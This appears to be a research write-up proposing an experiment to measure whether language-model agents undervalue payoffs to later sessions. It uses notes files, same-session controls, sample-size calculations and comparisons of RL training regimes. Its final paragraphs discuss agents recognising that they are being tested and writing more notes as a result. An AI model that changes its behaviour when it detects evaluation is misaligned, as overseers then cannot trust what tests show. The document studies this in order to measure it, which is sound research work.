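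An agent working on a task in a small repository discovers the database address. It can spend its few remaining turns improving its score on the current task, or use one of them to add a line to a notes file, which nobody has asked it to do. The score it gives up by writing the note is c, which is higher when the turn limit is tighter.

In the next session, a different model receives a new task in the same repository and can read the notes file, but nothing else from the first session. The experimenter uses the same frozen reading model throughout. Otherwise, training that improved the agent's reading would also make its notes more useful, and the experimenter could not tell whether the notes or the reading had improved.

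To measure the benefit of a note, the experimenter makes the agent write one in some randomly chosen runs and removes the option in others. Comparing the two groups gives the note's effect on both sessions. Random assignment is needed because an agent left to choose might write notes mainly when the task was easy and it had turns to spare. Forced notes may be worse than voluntary ones, so the experimenter should also delete a random half of the voluntary notes before the next session and measure how that session's results change.

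Suppose the reader solves 80 per cent of the tasks that need the address when it has the note, and 40 per cent when it doesn't. The note then raises the chance of success by 0.40 when the next task needs the address. If one task in eight needs it, the average benefit b is 0.05, and if half do, b is 0.20. The experimenter can therefore set b by choosing how often the next task needs the address, and can tell the agent that probability.

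The agent's prompt would come in three versions. The first doesn't mention another session. The second mentions that another session will follow but specifies that only the current one counts towards the score. The third specifies that both sessions count equally. Only the third version can reveal a short-horizon bias, because the other two don't clearly require the agent to give the sessions equal weight. The first shows how often the agent writes notes out of habit, and the second shows how often it writes them when the prompt merely mentions a later session. The experimenter could also score the next session without mentioning it, but the agent would then see the same prompt as in the first version.

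The most important part of the design is a control in which the reading model does its task before the agent's session ends, and its result counts towards that session's score. The agent again finds the address and decides whether to write it down. The reading model, its task, the notes file and the write cost are the same as before. If an agent writes readily in this control but rarely for a later session, poor note-writing cannot explain the difference.

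Searches of arXiv in October 2026 found no published experiment with this design. They were not exhaustive, so one may exist.

### From write rates to a weight

The experimenter now varies b in both settings and records how often the agent writes. A simple model of its choices is

log-odds of writing for the same session = a + k(b − c)

log-odds of writing for a later session = a + k(wb − c)

Here a is the agent's general inclination to write notes, which can be negative, and k is how strongly its choices respond to the payoffs (it is not the discount rate from earlier). The agent writes half the time when the log-odds are zero. At the values of b where that happens, the two right-hand sides are equal, so

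w = b for the same session / b for a later session

Suppose an agent writes half the time when the benefit is 0.05 in the same session, and half the time when the benefit is 0.20 in a later session. If writing takes equal effort in both cases, the agent's later-session weight is 0.05/0.20 = 0.25.

The same-session control separates a general reluctance to write from neglect of later sessions. Suppose the write cost c is really 0.02. An agent with no general reluctance would be indifferent at a same-session benefit of 0.02, not 0.05. Without the control, an experimenter would divide the cost by the later-session benefit, get a weight of 0.02/0.20 = 0.10, and wrongly count the agent's general reluctance as neglect of the future. Using the ratio of the two benefits also avoids the need for an exact value of c, since measuring a cost of two percentage points takes thousands of runs.

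The ratio can still be wrong if the agent misjudges probabilities. In the example, the ratio compares a one-in-eight chance in the control with a one-in-two chance in the later session. If the agent treated one in eight as one in five, its true weight would be 0.20/0.50 = 0.40, but the experimenter would calculate 0.25. The experimenter can check for this by fixing the probability and varying how hard the address is to find without the note.

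A few dozen trials would not be enough. To tell a write rate of 40 per cent from one of 30 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level and with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, each arm needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 350

trials. How precisely this fixes w depends on how sharply the agent responds to payoffs. If k is 20, raising the same-session benefit by 0.02 near the point of indifference raises the write rate by about 10 percentage points. With 350 trials around each of the two indifference points, the estimate of 0.25 would have a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.19 to 0.34. An agent that responded half as strongly would need four times as many trials for the same precision.

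Before estimating w, the experimenter should include some trials in which the note cannot help, for instance because the harness will delete the notes file when the session ends. These trials serve the same purpose as the investor's deadline. If an agent writes notes as often in these trials as in the others, its choices don't depend on the payoff, and the estimate of w would be meaningless.

### Comparing training methods

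A low w in a released model would show a bias but not where it came from. To find the source, the experimenter needs to measure w in the same model before reinforcement learning on tasks, after training with rewards from the current session only, and after training with rewards from both sessions. Some developers publish versions of their open models from before reinforcement learning, though these might first need some supervised training in using tools.

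Both kinds of training should use the same pairs of sessions, with the same notes file carried from the first session to the second. In within-episode training, the second session's score updates the model only for what it did in the second session. In cross-session training, that score also updates the model for what it did in the first. The methods are otherwise identical, so they can use equal compute. Jiang and colleagues made a similar comparison with LaMer, but they matched only the number of attempts, not the training time. Here, both methods run the sessions one after another, so they should take about the same time.

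The table shows some possible results, again with invented values of w.

| Before | Within-episode training | Cross-session training | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.60 | Cutting off the reward at the end of the session lowered w |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Something common to both kinds of training lowered w |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.60 | The model already had a low w, and cross-session training raised it |
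| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Neither kind of training changed w |

A fall from 0.60 to 0.25 only under within-episode training would support the hypothesis. In the last row, within-episode training might still have made the model write fewer notes. If the write rate fell equally for notes meant for the same session and notes meant for a later one, *a* would have fallen but *w* would not. That result would support the suppression claim but not the generalisation claim.

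A test of generalisation also needs test tasks that differ from the training tasks. A model trained on bug fixes with a notes file might learn only to avoid using notes files. The experimenter could measure w for other actions with later payoffs, such as adding a test that would catch a future mistake, or recording a supplier's address in an office task. If w is low there too, a narrow rule about notes is not a good explanation.

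Researchers could also run within-episode training both with and without the chance to write notes, because developers' own training probably mixes the two.

Each kind of training needs several independent runs, because two runs of the same method can produce different models by chance, and more test trials don't correct for that. Five runs of each kind plus the starting model make 11 models to test. At 700 trials per model, testing takes 7,700 pairs of sessions, not counting the trials needed to find the indifference points. For a model with a few billion parameters, training would probably take more compute than testing.

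### Ruling out other explanations

The same-session control accounts for most differences in skill, but not all. An agent can't pass on what it hasn't understood, as in Liu's text games, so the test uses a plain address that the agent clearly knows by the time it decides. The experimenter should still compare how much each trained version's notes help, since training could make the notes better or worse.

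The agent's belief in the later session is harder to control. If the agent assigns the promised session only a 50 per cent chance of taking place, a true weight of 0.50 will look like 0.25. Training could cause this doubt, because a model that has spent thousands of episodes in sandboxes with no later session may have learned not to expect one. It would then write fewer notes even if it valued later payoffs just as much. One remedy is to start each session with notes from an earlier one, as evidence that sessions do follow each other. The experimenter can also ask copies of the agent how likely the next session is, but should not ask the agent itself, since the question might prompt it to write notes.

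The instructions themselves can create a difference between the two settings. A prompt that announces a later session may sound like a request to prepare for it, and the results of Mazyaki and colleagues suggest that some models would comply. The wording of the two settings should therefore be as similar as possible. The version in which the later session doesn't count also helps, because if the agent writes just as often there, it is probably responding to the mention of a successor rather than to the payoff.

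Programmers often write notes at the end of a day's work, and a model that imitates this habit might write more for a later session than for the current one, which would make w look too high. Imitation would matter little if it affected both settings equally, because it would then be part of a. An imitated habit should respond weakly to the size of the benefit, so the experimenter should look at how the write rate changes with b as well as its average. An unfamiliar setting, like the invented language suggested in reply to Krueger's proposal, would also give the model less to copy.

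A model that recognises the test may write more notes. Stating the probability that notes will be useful makes recognition more likely, because real users rarely give an agent that information. Without it, the experimenter can't separate w from the agent's own guesses about whether the notes will be useful. The best compromise may be to run the test twice, once with stated probabilities and once in ordinary-looking repositories where the agent has to judge for itself. The ordinary version would not give a value for w. But if within-episode training lowered w in the explicit version and also reduced useful notes in the ordinary one, test recognition would be a less likely explanation for the result.
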